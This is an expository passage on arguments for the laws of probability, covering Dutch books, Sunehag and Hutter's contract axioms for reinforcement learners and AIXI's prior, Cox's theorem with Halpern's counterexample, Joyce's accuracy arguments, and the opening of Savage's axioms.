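The most obvious assumption is that a dollar is worth the same to the agent whatever else they win or lose. De Finetti kept the stakes small to make this plausible. Ramsey, who never heard of de Finetti, had already noted that small stakes bring in a reluctance to bother about trifles, and he measured stakes in utility instead. Gillies sides with de Finetti, on the ground that one can nearly always find a sum that is small for the bettor's fortune but large enough to make them think. De Finetti used to collect betting quotients on Italian football matches from his students, and from the porter, who usually did best. Stakes in utility avoid the problem with money but need a scale of utility, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale already uses probabilities. Ramsey instead derived both from preferences, which is more than a betting argument. (Demski's extended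 Dutch book, for preferences among propositions, also goes beyond belief.)

The agent must also be willing to take either side of a bet at a single price. Real dealers buy at one price and sell at a higher one. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if it rains and another pays a dollar if it doesn't, and a walker will buy either for 40 cents and sell either for 60. Buying both costs 80 cents and returns a dollar, while selling both brings in $1.20 and pays out a dollar. The walker avoids a sure loss without assigning rain a single probability, as does someone who refuses every bet.

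Betting arguments also assume that bets acceptable one by one are acceptable together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. They might take either of two $2 bets for the chance of a newspaper to read on the ride, but not both, since losing both would mean walking home. The Dutch book for additivity requires a person to accept three bets at once, so it fails against this person.

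The argument also assumes, less visibly, that the walker who believes in rain and in no rain to degree 0.6 each should pay 60 cents for a ticket on either. At that price, a ticket on rain gains them 40 cents if it rains and loses them 60 if it doesn't. Weighting each by 0.6 gives 24 − 36 = −12 cents, so they should refuse. The rain and no-rain columns balance at a price of 50 cents, and at that price the two tickets together cost the dollar they return. The walker reaches 60 cents only by treating the price as a certain cost and weighting the prize alone, which merges the columns as in the umbrella example. The Encyclopedia reports a more general point from the philosopher Brian Hedden. If a bet with zero expected value is always fair, then the degrees of belief in an event and in its negation already add up to 1, which is a good part of what the argument is meant to prove.

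Even an agent who grants all this may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may meet a generous one. If the bookmaker buys both tickets from the 0.6/0.6 walker instead of selling them, the walker gains 20 cents for certain. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and asks why a possible sure gain doesn't cancel the possible sure loss. His solution is to let agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent agent would then also sell the two tickets for $1.20, so incoherence would have no advantage to offset its losses.

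### The book as a sign of inconsistency

Many defenders answer that the loss of money only illustrates an inconsistency in a person's valuations, a view Brian Skyrms attributes to Ramsey. Two tickets that cover every kind of weather together pay exactly one dollar. The walker values the pair at $1.20 but values a dollar itself at $1. Ramsey wrote that such a person's choices would depend on the form in which the options were offered, "which would be absurd". The valuations conflict whether or not anybody trades on them, so it does not matter that the walker might refuse to bet or might meet a generous bookmaker.

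This answer narrows the argument. The two tickets are worth the same as the dollar only if the values of separate bets can be added together, which the bus passenger denied. Also, not every violation involves giving one thing two values. The Encyclopedia mentions a person who is less than fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem because they haven't heard of the proof. They violate the laws of probability, which require certainty about every logical truth, but they need not have given the theorem two prices. Their doubt also looks like a sensible response to what they know. Logical induction handles such cases by letting only traders with limited computation place the bets.

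The inconsistency also lies in the walker's valuations, and beliefs produce valuations only together with preferences. David Christensen tried to trace the fault to the beliefs alone. He argued that incoherent beliefs would be defective in a "simple agent" who cares only about money, and are therefore defective in anyone. The Encyclopedia objects that even there the fault lies in the beliefs and preferences together, and that the same beliefs might do no harm alongside other preferences. The argument therefore supports only the conditional claim that if degrees of belief guide the valuation of options in the standard way, they must obey the laws of probability or the valuations will be self-defeating. Ramsey seems to have reached a similar position. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* dropped the psychological reading of his earlier essay and treated probability as a consistency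 condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

### From bets to contracts

A betting argument that needs values may as well state them at the start. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, do this for artificial agents. A reinforcement learning agent acts, observes the result and receives numerical rewards, and its task is to maximize their total. The designer chooses the rewards, so value is additive for this agent by stipulation.

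Suppose one of *m* events will happen. A *contract* is a list of *m* numbers, the reward in each event, which may be negative. The agent can accept the contract or reject it and get zero. Sunehag and Hutter call the agent rational if it meets four conditions:

1. It finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. A contract *x* is acceptable if and only if −*x*, the other side of the deal, is rejectable.
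3. Sums of acceptable contracts are acceptable, and so are their multiples by any non-negative number.
4. A contract that can't lose is acceptable, and one that loses in every event is not.

These axioms are largely the bookmaker's assumptions. The first two commit the agent to taking one side or the other of any deal. The third assumes that money has constant value and that acceptable bets remain acceptable when bundled, and the fourth rules out a sure loss. The walker who assigns 0.6 to both rain and dry accepts the contract (0.4, −0.6), a rain ticket at 60 cents, and (−0.6, 0.4), a dry ticket at the same price. By the third axiom, the walker must also accept their sum, (−0.2, −0.2), which the fourth forbids.

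### The half-space theorem

The theorem is that a rational agent has probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ such that it accepts any contract with a positive expected reward, Σ*pᵢxᵢ* > 0, and refuses any with a negative one. It may accept or refuse contracts with an expected reward of zero. The *pᵢ* are unique if we require them to add up to 1.

The proof is easiest to picture with two events, rain and dry weather. Each contract is a point in the plane, with its reward for rain on one axis and its reward for dry weather on the other. The acceptable contracts form a set *Z*. By the fourth condition, *Z* contains every point where both rewards are positive and none where both are negative. It remains to find the boundary of *Z* in the other two quadrants, where one reward is positive and the other negative.

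The third condition makes *Z* a convex cone, so it contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members. The set of rejectable contracts, −*Z*, is also a convex cone. Suppose some contract *x* were in the interior of both, meaning that both also contained every contract close enough to *x*. Then −*x* would also be in the interior of *Z*, and adding contracts near *x* to contracts near −*x* would put a small disc around the origin into *Z*. Since *Z* contains all positive multiples of its members, it would then contain the whole plane, including the contracts that always lose, which is impossible. The interiors of the two cones therefore don't overlap.

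So, as in the proof about choosing a successor, a line (in higher dimensions, a hyperplane) separates the two cones. The line passes through the origin because the zero contract is both acceptable and rejectable. The first two conditions ensure that the cones together cover the plane, so *Z* contains everything strictly on its own side of the line. *Z* is therefore a half-plane, possibly without part of its edge.

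The probabilities are the coordinates of the arrow at right angles to that line, scaled to add up to 1. They can't be negative, because a contract that pays 1 in one event and 0 in the rest can't lose and so must be acceptable. For a walker whose probability of rain is 0.4, the line consists of the contracts for which 0.4 times the rain reward plus 0.6 times the dry reward is zero, so the slope of the line determines the 0.4.

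### Learning and acting

Let the walker now also watch a barometer, so that an event has two parts. Their probabilities might be these:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer falling | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Barometer steady | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A contract about rain alone is a special case of a contract on both parts, so the walker can already judge it. Its expected reward depends only on the column totals, so the overall probability of rain is 0.4.

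Sunehag and Hutter define conditional decisions in a similar way. To judge a contract on rain given a falling barometer, the agent extends it to a contract that pays nothing if the barometer is steady, and checks whether the extended contract is in its original set *Z*. The expected reward is then 0.3 times the rain reward plus 0.1 times the dry reward. Dividing by 0.4, the total probability of a falling barometer, doesn't change the sign, so the decision stays the same. The weights become 0.75 and 0.25, the conditional probabilities. The probability of a falling barometer times that of rain given a falling barometer is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. The probability of rain times that of a falling barometer given rain is also 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Bayes' rule follows because both products equal the table's entry for rain with a falling barometer.

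All this concerns contracts the walker judges before looking. Whether they should still use 0.75 after seeing the barometer fall is another matter. Ian Hacking observed in 1967, as *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* recounts, that an agent whose new beliefs obey the laws of probability is safe from any book based on those beliefs, however it arrived at them. David Lewis found a book that spans the two times. Suppose the walker plans to move only to 0.5 if the barometer falls. Beforehand, the bookmaker sells them three bets at prices they find fair:

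- $1 if the barometer falls and it rains, for 30 cents;
- 75 cents if the barometer is steady, for 45 cents;
- 25 cents if the barometer falls, for 10 cents.

The walker has paid 85 cents. If the barometer is steady, they get 75 cents back. If it falls, they get 25 cents, and the bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on rain from them at the walker's new price of 50 cents. That ticket cancels the first bet, so they again end up with 75 cents and lose 10 cents in either case.

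The bookmaker needs to know the plan in advance, so the strategy fails against someone who simply changes their mind. The Encyclopedia adds Dmitri Gallow's result that the possible pieces of evidence must also be mutually exclusive. Otherwise, similar strategies work against agents who do update by conditional probability. In the *Axioms* paper, the step from old decisions to new ones is a definition. Sunehag and Hutter later stated it as a separate principle, time consistency, under which an observation doesn't change a choice that remains compatible with it.

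An agent's actions can also affect which event happens. Sunehag and Hutter treat a choice between two actions as a choice between two environments, each with its own event and contract. They treat preferring the first action with contract *x* to the second with contract *y* as accepting the combined contract *x* − *y* on the pair of events. The half-space theorem then gives a separate set of probabilities for what follows each action, and the agent picks the action with the higher expected reward. A finite series of decisions reduces to a single choice among *policies*, which each specify an action for every possible history.

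This extension is demanding because, to satisfy the axioms, the agent must have a view on contracts that nobody could ever settle. Such a contract depends on what would follow each of the two actions, and only one of them will happen.

### One task or every task

The first condition, completeness, makes the probabilities unique. If an agent accepts only contracts that can't lose, its *Z* is a single quadrant. Any line through the origin that avoids the inside of that quadrant separates *Z* from −*Z*, so every probability of rain fits the agent's behaviour. Each further contract it judges rules out some of the lines, and only a view on every contract leaves just one. The walker's choice to take the umbrella, for example, showed only that their degree of belief in rain was at least 0.3. Similarly, the behaviour of a dealer who buys rain tickets at 40 cents and sells them at 60 fits every probability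 in between.

An agent with a single task may therefore need no probabilities. Sunehag and Hutter give the example of ordering a pizza. If two companies' pizzas are equally good and cost the same, it is enough to believe that one company is more likely to deliver on time, without putting a number on how likely. A cleaning robot that earns rewards for collecting dust and penalties for falling down the stairs also faces only one contract, so it needs only a set of rules that suits that contract. But if an agent chooses consistently however the rewards are changed, it acts as if it had a probability for every event. Sunehag and Hutter call these probabilities implicit because the agent, which might be a human, a dog or a computer program, need not represent them.

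The case for probability is thus stronger for a general-purpose agent than for a specialised one, but it still depends on reward structures that the agent may never face. An agent that handles a thousand tasks well has judged a thousand contracts, and many slightly different sets of probabilities may fit all of those judgments.

### Infinitely many states

De Finetti's theorem yields *finite* additivity: for any finite number of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Standard probability theory also assumes *countable* additivity, which extends this to an infinite list of events. Someone who thinks that a positive integer has been picked with no number favoured can satisfy finite additivity but not countable additivity. They must give each number probability 0, because if each had the same positive probability, enough of them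 would add up to more than 1. Under countable additivity, the probability that some number was picked would be the sum of these zeros, which is 0, but it should be 1. De Finetti and Savage both thought such beliefs reasonable and declined to require countable additivity.

A Dutch book argument supports the stronger law. Someone who gives each number probability 0 will sell a $1 ticket on it for nothing. If they sell a ticket on every number, they are certain to lose a dollar. But this takes infinitely many bets, which no one could place or settle, so the Encyclopedia calls the loss purely theoretical.

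Sunehag and Hutter focus on which contracts the agent must judge rather than on the number of bets, since a single contract can specify a reward for each of infinitely many states. If the agent judges only contracts whose rewards shrink towards zero along the list of states (the space *c*₀), they conclude that its probabilities are countably additive. If it judges every contract with bounded rewards (the space *ℓ*<sup>∞</sup>), they get only finite additivity. The seller of all those tickets ends up with a contract that loses a dollar in every state, which belongs to *ℓ*<sup>∞</sup> but not to *c*₀.

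As printed, the result for *c*₀ needs one more condition. An agent could give every state probability 0 and judge a contract only by whether its rewards far along the list are non-negative. (Where the sign never settles, an ultrafilter, a device from set theory, gives consistent verdicts.) This agent meets all four conditions, but no countably additive probability describes it. The proof fails because this agent's set of acceptable contracts has no interior, which the separating-hyperplane step requires. For any *n*, the agent accepts a contract that loses 1 in the first state, ½ in the second and so on down to 1/*n* in the *n*th, with nothing after that. But it must refuse the same contract with the losses continued for ever, although the two differ by less and less as *n* grows. A continuity axiom, which requires the limit of a convergent sequence of acceptable contracts to be acceptable,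 excludes this agent, and the conclusion then holds.

For bounded contracts, Sunehag and Hutter recover countable additivity with a condition they call monotonicity, which says that replacing a contract's payoffs with zeros after enough states must not change the decision. This condition is too strong. Suppose the states have probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and a contract pays 1, −3, 3, −3, 3 and so on. Cut off after one state, it is worth ½, after two −¼, and after three ⅛. The sign keeps alternating, so the decision keeps changing as more states are included. A similar contract violates monotonicity for any agent that gives infinitely many states a positive probability. A weaker condition in the same paper is enough for countable additivity. It requires only that the expected reward of the shortened contract approach that of the full one as more states are included.

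The agent may also have to judge contracts whose rewards grow without limit, though no faster than some set rate. In that case its probabilities can again be countably additive, but they must fall fast enough along the list to keep every expected reward finite. The stakes an agent is prepared to consider therefore limit how much probability it can give to possibilities far along the list.

### The prior in AIXI

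The infinite case matters because of AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each one a weight before observing anything. It then follows the policy with the highest weighted total reward and discards environments that its observations contradict. Hutter's original definition assumed these weights, which are the agent's prior.

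Sunehag and Hutter treat each environment as a state. A policy earns some total reward *V*<sub>ν</sub> in each environment ν, so a policy is a contract over environments. If the agent's choices among such contracts are rational, and a suitable continuity condition holds, the theorem gives weights *w*<sub>ν</sub> such that the agent prefers the policy with the largest Σ*w*<sub>ν</sub>*V*<sub>ν</sub>, which is AIXI's rule. The argument assumes that total rewards are finite and requires the agent to judge every contract in the space, including those that no policy produces.

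This shows that the agent has a prior, but not which one. Sunehag and Hutter (2011) say in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that rationality alone would allow any initial beliefs. To get AIXI's weights, they add a principle of indifference over computer code, under which each bit of a program is as likely to be 0 as 1. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets roughly a thousandth of the other's weight.

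But the probabilities that indifference gives depend on the code. In their example, a box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code that first separates fruit from vegetables gives the carrot a probability of ½, while a code with one symbol for each object gives it ⅓. For programs, they require a universal machine, which can run any other machine's programs once a fixed prefix is added to them. An environment's weight under any other computable code is then at most a fixed multiple of its weight on the universal machine. That multiple can be very large, and the choice of universal machine remains open.

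The choice may matter less in the long run. The *Axioms* paper considers an agent that maximises its reward as a share of the best possible. It proves that if every environment in the class has a positive weight, the agent's reward comes to equal the best still attainable, whichever environment is the real one. But this holds only if some sequence of policies can achieve this in all of the environments, which excludes worlds where an early mistake is permanent and the agent can't know in time which action to avoid.

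Even with a fixed class of environments, the weights depend on how one measures value across them. Suppose an agent maximises expected reward with equal weights on two environments, and the best possible total reward is 1 in the first and 10 in the second. Sunehag and Hutter point out that the same initial choice also maximises the expected share of the best possible reward, with weights of 1/11 and 10/11. To say which pair of weights is the agent's prior, one must already know whether a unit of reward counts equally in both environments.

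## Cox's theorem and accuracy: probability derived without choices

A prior inferred from an agent's choices depends on how one measures the agent's rewards. One can also argue for the laws of probability without mentioning choices or rewards. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox asked what rules a numerical measure of plausibility must follow to agree with logic, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce asked which degrees of belief lie closest to the truth.

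### Cox's two conditions

Cox starts with a number for how plausible one proposition is given another. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, states the core of the theorem as two conditions on these numbers:

- The plausibility of a negation depends only on that of the original. If rain has plausibility *x*, no rain has plausibility *S*(*x*), for some fixed function *S*.
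- The plausibility of a conjunction depends only on that of one part, and that of the other part given the first. If rain has plausibility *y*, and a late train given rain has plausibility *x*, then rain and a late train together have plausibility *F*(*x*, *y*), for some fixed function *F*.

The second condition has to use the plausibility of a late train *given rain*, because the separate plausibilities of rain and a late train don't determine the plausibility of both together. For example, heads and tails are equally plausible on a single coin toss, but "heads and heads" is possible while "heads and tails" is not.

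Probabilities meet both conditions, with *S*(*x*) = 1 − *x* and *F*(*x*, *y*) = *xy*. Cox tried to derive these formulas, up to a change of scale, from weaker assumptions, including that *F* and *S* are smooth. Later versions of the theorem usually require *F* to be continuous and strictly increasing.

### From associativity to the product and sum rules

Suppose rain has plausibility *z*, a late train given rain has *y*, and a missed meeting given both has *x*. The walker can combine the rain with the late train and then add the meeting, or combine the train with the meeting and then add the rain. Both routes lead to the same proposition, so

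*F*(*x*, *F*(*y*, *z*)) = *F*(*F*(*x*, *y*), *z*).

Multiplication and any rescaled version of it satisfy this associativity equation, and they are the only solutions if *F* is continuous and strictly increasing. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) takes this result from a theorem by the mathematician János Aczél, but coin tosses can illustrate the idea.

Let *h* be the plausibility that a bent coin lands heads, on whatever scale the walker uses. If the tosses don't affect each other, two heads in a row have plausibility *F*(*h*, *h*), three have *F*(*h*, *F*(*h*, *h*)), and so on. By associativity, a run of five has the same plausibility whether we split it into two and three or four and one, so combining two runs adds their lengths. Since *F* is continuous, there is also a plausibility *k* with *F*(*k*, *k*) = *h*, which counts as half a toss, and another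 that counts as a quarter. In this way every plausibility between impossibility and certainty corresponds to some length *t*. If we relabel each one as (½)<sup>*t*</sup>, adding lengths becomes multiplying labels, which gives the product rule: the plausibility of A and B is that of A times that of B given A.

The rule for negation comes from a similar comparison. Let rain have the relabelled plausibility *y* and a downpour *x*. To reach "rain but no downpour", the walker can start from rain and exclude a downpour, or start from no downpour and exclude dry weather. The two routes agree only if

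*y* · *S*(*x*/*y*) = *S*(*x*) · *S*(*S*(*y*)/*S*(*x*)).

This, together with the fact that negating twice changes nothing, leads to *S*(*x*) = (1 − *x<sup>m</sup>*)<sup>1/*m*</sup> for some positive *m*. The unknown *m* appears because the ½ in the relabelling was arbitrary. Raising every plausibility to the power *m* preserves the product rule and turns *S* into 1 − *x*. Drizzle, which is rain without a downpour, then has probability *y*(1 − *x*/*y*) = *y* − *x*. So the probabilities of drizzle and downpour add up to the probability of rain, as additivity requires.

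The rescaling makes this conclusion weaker than it sounds. The walker who believes in rain and in no rain to degree 0.6 each, and who lost 20 cents to the bookmaker, need not violate Cox's conditions. If 0.6 for a proposition always goes with 0.6 for its negation, then 0.6 is this walker's number for an even chance, and raising every plausibility to the power 1.36 turns it into ½. The walker would violate the conditions by also giving a late train 0.6 and a punctual one 0.5, because no single function *S* can take 0.6 to both 0.6 and 0.5. The bookmaker could profit from the walker's two 0.6s only because degrees of belief serve as prices in the betting argument, which fixes their scale.

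### Halpern's twelve states

The associativity argument establishes the equation only for values *x*, *y* and *z* that some chain of propositions has, and a finite set of states contains only finitely many chains. Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, used this gap to build plausibilities that meet Cox's conditions but that no rescaling can turn into probabilities. The example has twelve weighted states in four groups of three.

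| Group | Weights | First state, given the first two | First two, given the group | First state, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| B | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| C | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| D | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

Halpern also multiplies the weights in groups B, C and D by large powers of ten to keep the groups from interfering with each other. In each row, *F* applied to the first two fractions must give the third. With ordinary probabilities, row D would end in 3/19. Halpern moves a tiny weight δ from the first state of that group to the second whenever the evidence rules out none of the group's states.

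Rows A and C now give *F*(*F*(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = *F*(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19. Rows B and D give *F*(3/5, *F*(5/11, 11/19)) = *F*(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19. So *F* isn't associative. Yet Halpern proves that a suitable *F* exists, that it can be infinitely differentiable, and that it is strictly increasing wherever neither argument is zero. No contradiction arises, because no chain of propositions has 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in succession.

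These plausibilities differ from a probability function by at most δ, and Halpern conjectures that anything satisfying Cox's conditions is close to a probability function in some sense. The example is therefore a bigger problem for the proof than for the use of probabilities. Halpern reaches the same conclusion, because probability has other justifications.

The mathematician Jeff Paris had already given a rigorous proof in 1994, with an added richness condition. The condition requires that, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, there is a chain of propositions whose successive plausibilities are arbitrarily close to those numbers. Continuity then extends associativity to all values. No finite set of states is rich enough to meet this condition, but one can meet it by again adding endless coin tosses to the walker's weather, or by requiring the same *F* and *S* to govern every subject the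 walker might think about. Halpern considers the second approach perhaps more reasonable, although it still excludes an agent whose beliefs come in only finitely many grades.

Another repair is to assume that the equations hold for all numbers. Cox did this for associativity in 1946, which Halpern first overlooked and later acknowledged. But this assumption puts conditions on plausibilities that no proposition has, and Halpern finds the equation for negation especially hard to see as natural. All of these repairs add structural axioms, which applied work often omits. For example, *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) presents probability as the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths, but lists no richness condition among Cox's assumptions.

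The requirement that *F* be strictly increasing also matters. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade gave a finite example in which a conjunction gets the smaller of the two plausibilities, and no rescaling turns the plausibilities into probabilities. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) relaxes the requirement and claims that this "minimum" rule yields possibility theory, in which "A or B" is as plausible as the more plausible of the two. That can't be right unless the condition on negation is dropped too. "Rain or no rain" has plausibility 1, so in possibility theory either rain or no rain must have plausibility 1. The condition on negation would then give the other plausibility 0, whereas possibility theory allows both to be fully possible.

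### Plausibility as a single number

Even with these repairs, Cox's theorem assumes that plausibility is a real number. Any two real numbers can be compared, so, as Halpern points out, no two propositions can be incomparable. But a walker may have no view on whether rain tomorrow is more plausible than a happy ending to the next novel they read. Assuming that all propositions can be compared in plausibility is like assuming that preferences are complete, and it is open to the same doubts.

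*Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) defends the use of numbers for plausibility by analogy with temperature, which we represent by numbers because "hotter than" is transitive. But transitivity isn't enough. We can also compare the temperatures of any two bodies, and the dispute is over whether we can compare the plausibilities of any two propositions. Edwin Jaynes, the physicist who did most to popularise Cox's theorem, conceded that plausibilities with only a partial order might be a reasonable alternative.

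### Joyce's argument from accuracy

Cox's theorem concerns how beliefs fit together and leaves open whether they are accurate. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce 1998) starts from accuracy instead. Joyce objects that the Dutch book argument gives a prudential reason to obey the laws of probability, when we want a reason connected with truth. A full belief is either true or false, but a degree of belief can be closer to the truth or further from it. Joyce argues that a rational agent must aim for degrees of belief that are as close to the truth as possible.

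Meteorologists' standard measure of this is the *Brier score*, the sum of the squared differences between each degree of belief and the truth value of its proposition (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. The walker whose degrees of belief are both 0.6 scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 on a wet day.

| Belief in rain, in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
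| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Whatever the weather, the 0.6/0.6 walker would have been more accurate with 0.5 and 0.5, and the 0.4/0.8 walker with 0.3 and 0.7. We can see why such an improvement always exists by plotting the two beliefs as a point in a square. A wet day is the corner (1, 0), a dry day is the corner (0, 1), and the points that obey the laws of probability form the diagonal between them. A perpendicular dropped from any point off the diagonal meets it at a point closer to both corners.

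De Finetti had already proved this for the Brier score, but he framed it as a game in which a player reports numbers, pays the score as a fine, and wants to keep the fine as small as possible. Joyce dropped the fine and treated inaccuracy as bad in itself.

### The general theorem

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves the result not only for squared penalties but for every score that is *additive*, *continuous* and *strictly proper*. An additive score is a sum over propositions. With a continuous score, small changes in belief make small changes in the score. With a strictly proper score, an agent with probability *p* for an event expects a better score from *p* than from any other number. Under the Brier score, someone who gives an event probability 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. If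 the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, reporting 0.65 instead of 0.6 would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so the plain distance isn't proper.

For any score with these properties, beliefs that break the laws of probability are less accurate in every state than some beliefs that obey them. If beliefs obey the laws, no other beliefs are at least as accurate in every state.

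The proof generalises the picture of the square. Each state gives a list of truth values, and beliefs obey the laws of probability exactly when they are a weighted average of such lists. Coherent beliefs therefore form a convex region with the lists as its corners. Every proper score corresponds to a kind of distance, and the point in the region nearest to an incoherent set of beliefs is closer to every corner than those beliefs are. The converse uses expectations, like the converse of the Dutch book theorem. A coherent agent expects its own beliefs to score strictly better than any others, which would be impossible if some other beliefs scored at least as well in every state.

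Pettigrew (2022), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, set out to remove the first property. His original proof was flawed, but Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss each found a correct one. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, identified the weakest condition that can replace continuity. Some such condition is necessary. For two states, Pruss describes a strictly proper score whose value jumps at one point, leaving a gap between the scores that coherent beliefs can reach. If incoherent beliefs get a score just inside that gap, no coherent beliefs beat them in both states.

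### Which scores are legitimate

The accuracy argument depends mostly on how inaccuracy is scored. If exactly one of three propositions is true and inaccuracy is the plain distance between beliefs and truth values, believing each proposition to degree ⅓ scores ⅔ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 4/3. Believing each to degree 0 scores 1, whichever is true, so the incoherent beliefs are less inaccurate in every state. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* concludes that the argument depends on ruling this measure out.

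Joyce's original conditions ruled it out by requiring that splitting the difference between two equally inaccurate sets of beliefs always improves accuracy. Maher replied in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that Joyce's reasoning supports only the weaker claim that splitting the difference never reduces accuracy, and this claim isn't enough to prove the theorem. Joyce later agreed in *Accuracy and Coherence* that some of the 1998 conditions were not well justified.

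Joyce's newer defence appeals to evidence. If an agent learns only that a certain probability function gives the objective chances, it ought to adopt that function. A good score should therefore never give the agent a reason to abandon it, and a similar argument supports strict propriety. Alan Hájek objects that propositions about the chances may not have chances themselves, and the Encyclopedia extends the objection to propositions of ethics and mathematics. The argument also privileges probability functions over other beliefs. Strict propriety has the same bias, since it requires beliefs to have the best expected score, calculated from those beliefs themselves, only if they are coherent.

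Pruss (2022) develops this complaint on behalf of someone who rejects the laws of probability but has a method of acting on incoherent beliefs that avoids Dutch books. Such a person has the same reasons as anyone else for wanting propriety, but in their case these reasons support a stronger condition, which conflicts with the theorem's other assumptions. Pruss concludes that accuracy arguments provide some evidence for the laws of probability, "but not very much". That seems fair, because the theorem gives a good reason to be coherent to someone who already thinks coherent beliefs should be evaluated with a proper score, but a much weaker reason to anyone else.

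### When a more accurate rival is no help

Even if the choice of score is settled, an agent can know that its beliefs are dominated and still have a reason not to adopt any that dominate them. The Encyclopedia describes an agent who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, and who believes in heads to degree 0.7 and in tails to degree 0.6. Under the Brier score, the coherent beliefs that beat this pair in both states put heads between about 0.53 and 0.57, which contradicts the evidence. The sensible correction, 0.7 and 0.3, isn't among them, because it scores 0.98 if the coin lands tails, which is worse than the original pair's 0.65.

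The theorem also compares sets of beliefs only when they are about the same propositions. A walker with 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain would cut their score from 0.50 to 0.25 by dropping the second belief. Averaging the scores instead of adding them removes this incentive but creates another, to have no beliefs except certainty in a tautology, which scores a perfect 0. In *A Contextual Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism*, Kelley (2023) notes that the usual conditions on a score can contradict each other when there are infinitely many propositions. In the general version of the argument, Kelley accepts that some sets of beliefs have no measurable accuracy.

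A further difficulty arises when an agent's beliefs affect whether they are true. For example, a mind-reader might control whether X is true. If you believe X to degree 0.8 and its negation to degree 0.1, the mind-reader makes X true. If you hold any other beliefs, the mind-reader makes X false when your belief in it is above 0.5 and true otherwise. The incoherent pair has an inaccuracy of only 0.05, and every alternative is less accurate. The coherent pair 0.85 and 0.15 would be more accurate if the truth of X were held fixed, but adopting it makes X false. Joyce and Pettigrew both respond by restricting the dominance principle to cases where beliefs don't influence the facts. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about can't assume it is in such a case.

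### From belief to action

Suppose the walker's belief in rain is 0.4, coherent and undominated. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7, and leaving it has 0.6, so the walker should take it if the rule is to maximize expected utility. A second walker with the same beliefs might compare only the options' best outcomes and leave the umbrella at home. Neither Cox nor Joyce gives the second walker any reason to change, because Cox's theorem doesn't involve utility and accuracy is the only thing of value in Joyce's argument.

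Joyce, however, borrows from decision theory. He treats sets of beliefs as options and their inaccuracy as a loss, rejects dominated options, and uses expected losses to say which scores are proper. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler object that measuring this loss by a number, and averaging it, requires its own representation theorem. They argue that the methods of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage can't provide one here.

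Mark Schervish and Ben Levinstein link accuracy to choice. They score a belief by the average utility of acting on it across all the decisions an agent might face. They find that any continuous weighting of those decisions gives a continuous, strictly proper score, and that every such score comes from some weighting. This would explain why accuracy is worth having and why proper scores are the right ones, but it assumes that the agent already uses its beliefs to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

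## Savage: probability and utility both derived from preference

Savage's theorem gives the second walker, who compares only the options' best outcomes, a reason to change, which Cox's and Joyce's arguments do not. Savage published it in 1954 in *The Foundations of Statistics*, and the economist David Kreps later called it "the crowning glory of choice theory". The theorem derives both a probability function over states and a utility function over outcomes from a ranking of acts that satisfies seven axioms, numbered P1 to P7.

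For Savage, an act is a function from states to outcomes, so a list of what the agent gets in each state describes it completely. Carrying the umbrella is the function that assigns the comfortable stroll to both rain and dry weather. Two states and three outcomes give nine functions, and *P1* requires the walker to rank all nine completely and transitively, including some the walker couldn't perform, such as an act that yields the miserable wet stroll in dry weather. Three of the nine are *constant acts*, which yield the same outcome in every state, and their ranking gives the ranking of the outcomes.

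### The sure-thing principle

Under *P2*, the *sure-thing principle*, if two acts have the same outcome throughout some event (a set of states), replacing that shared outcome with another shared outcome must not change how the acts are ranked. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, illustrate this with bets on a three-horse race.

| Bet | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
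| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Bets f and g both pay nothing if C wins. Changing that payoff to $100 in both bets turns f into f′ and g into g′, so anyone who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′.

The second walker breaks this axiom. Suppose two acts both yield the very comfortable stroll in dry weather, but in rain the first yields the comfortable stroll and the second yields the wet one. This walker is indifferent between them because their best outcomes are the same. But if both acts yield the wet stroll in dry weather, with the rain outcomes unchanged, the walker prefers the first.

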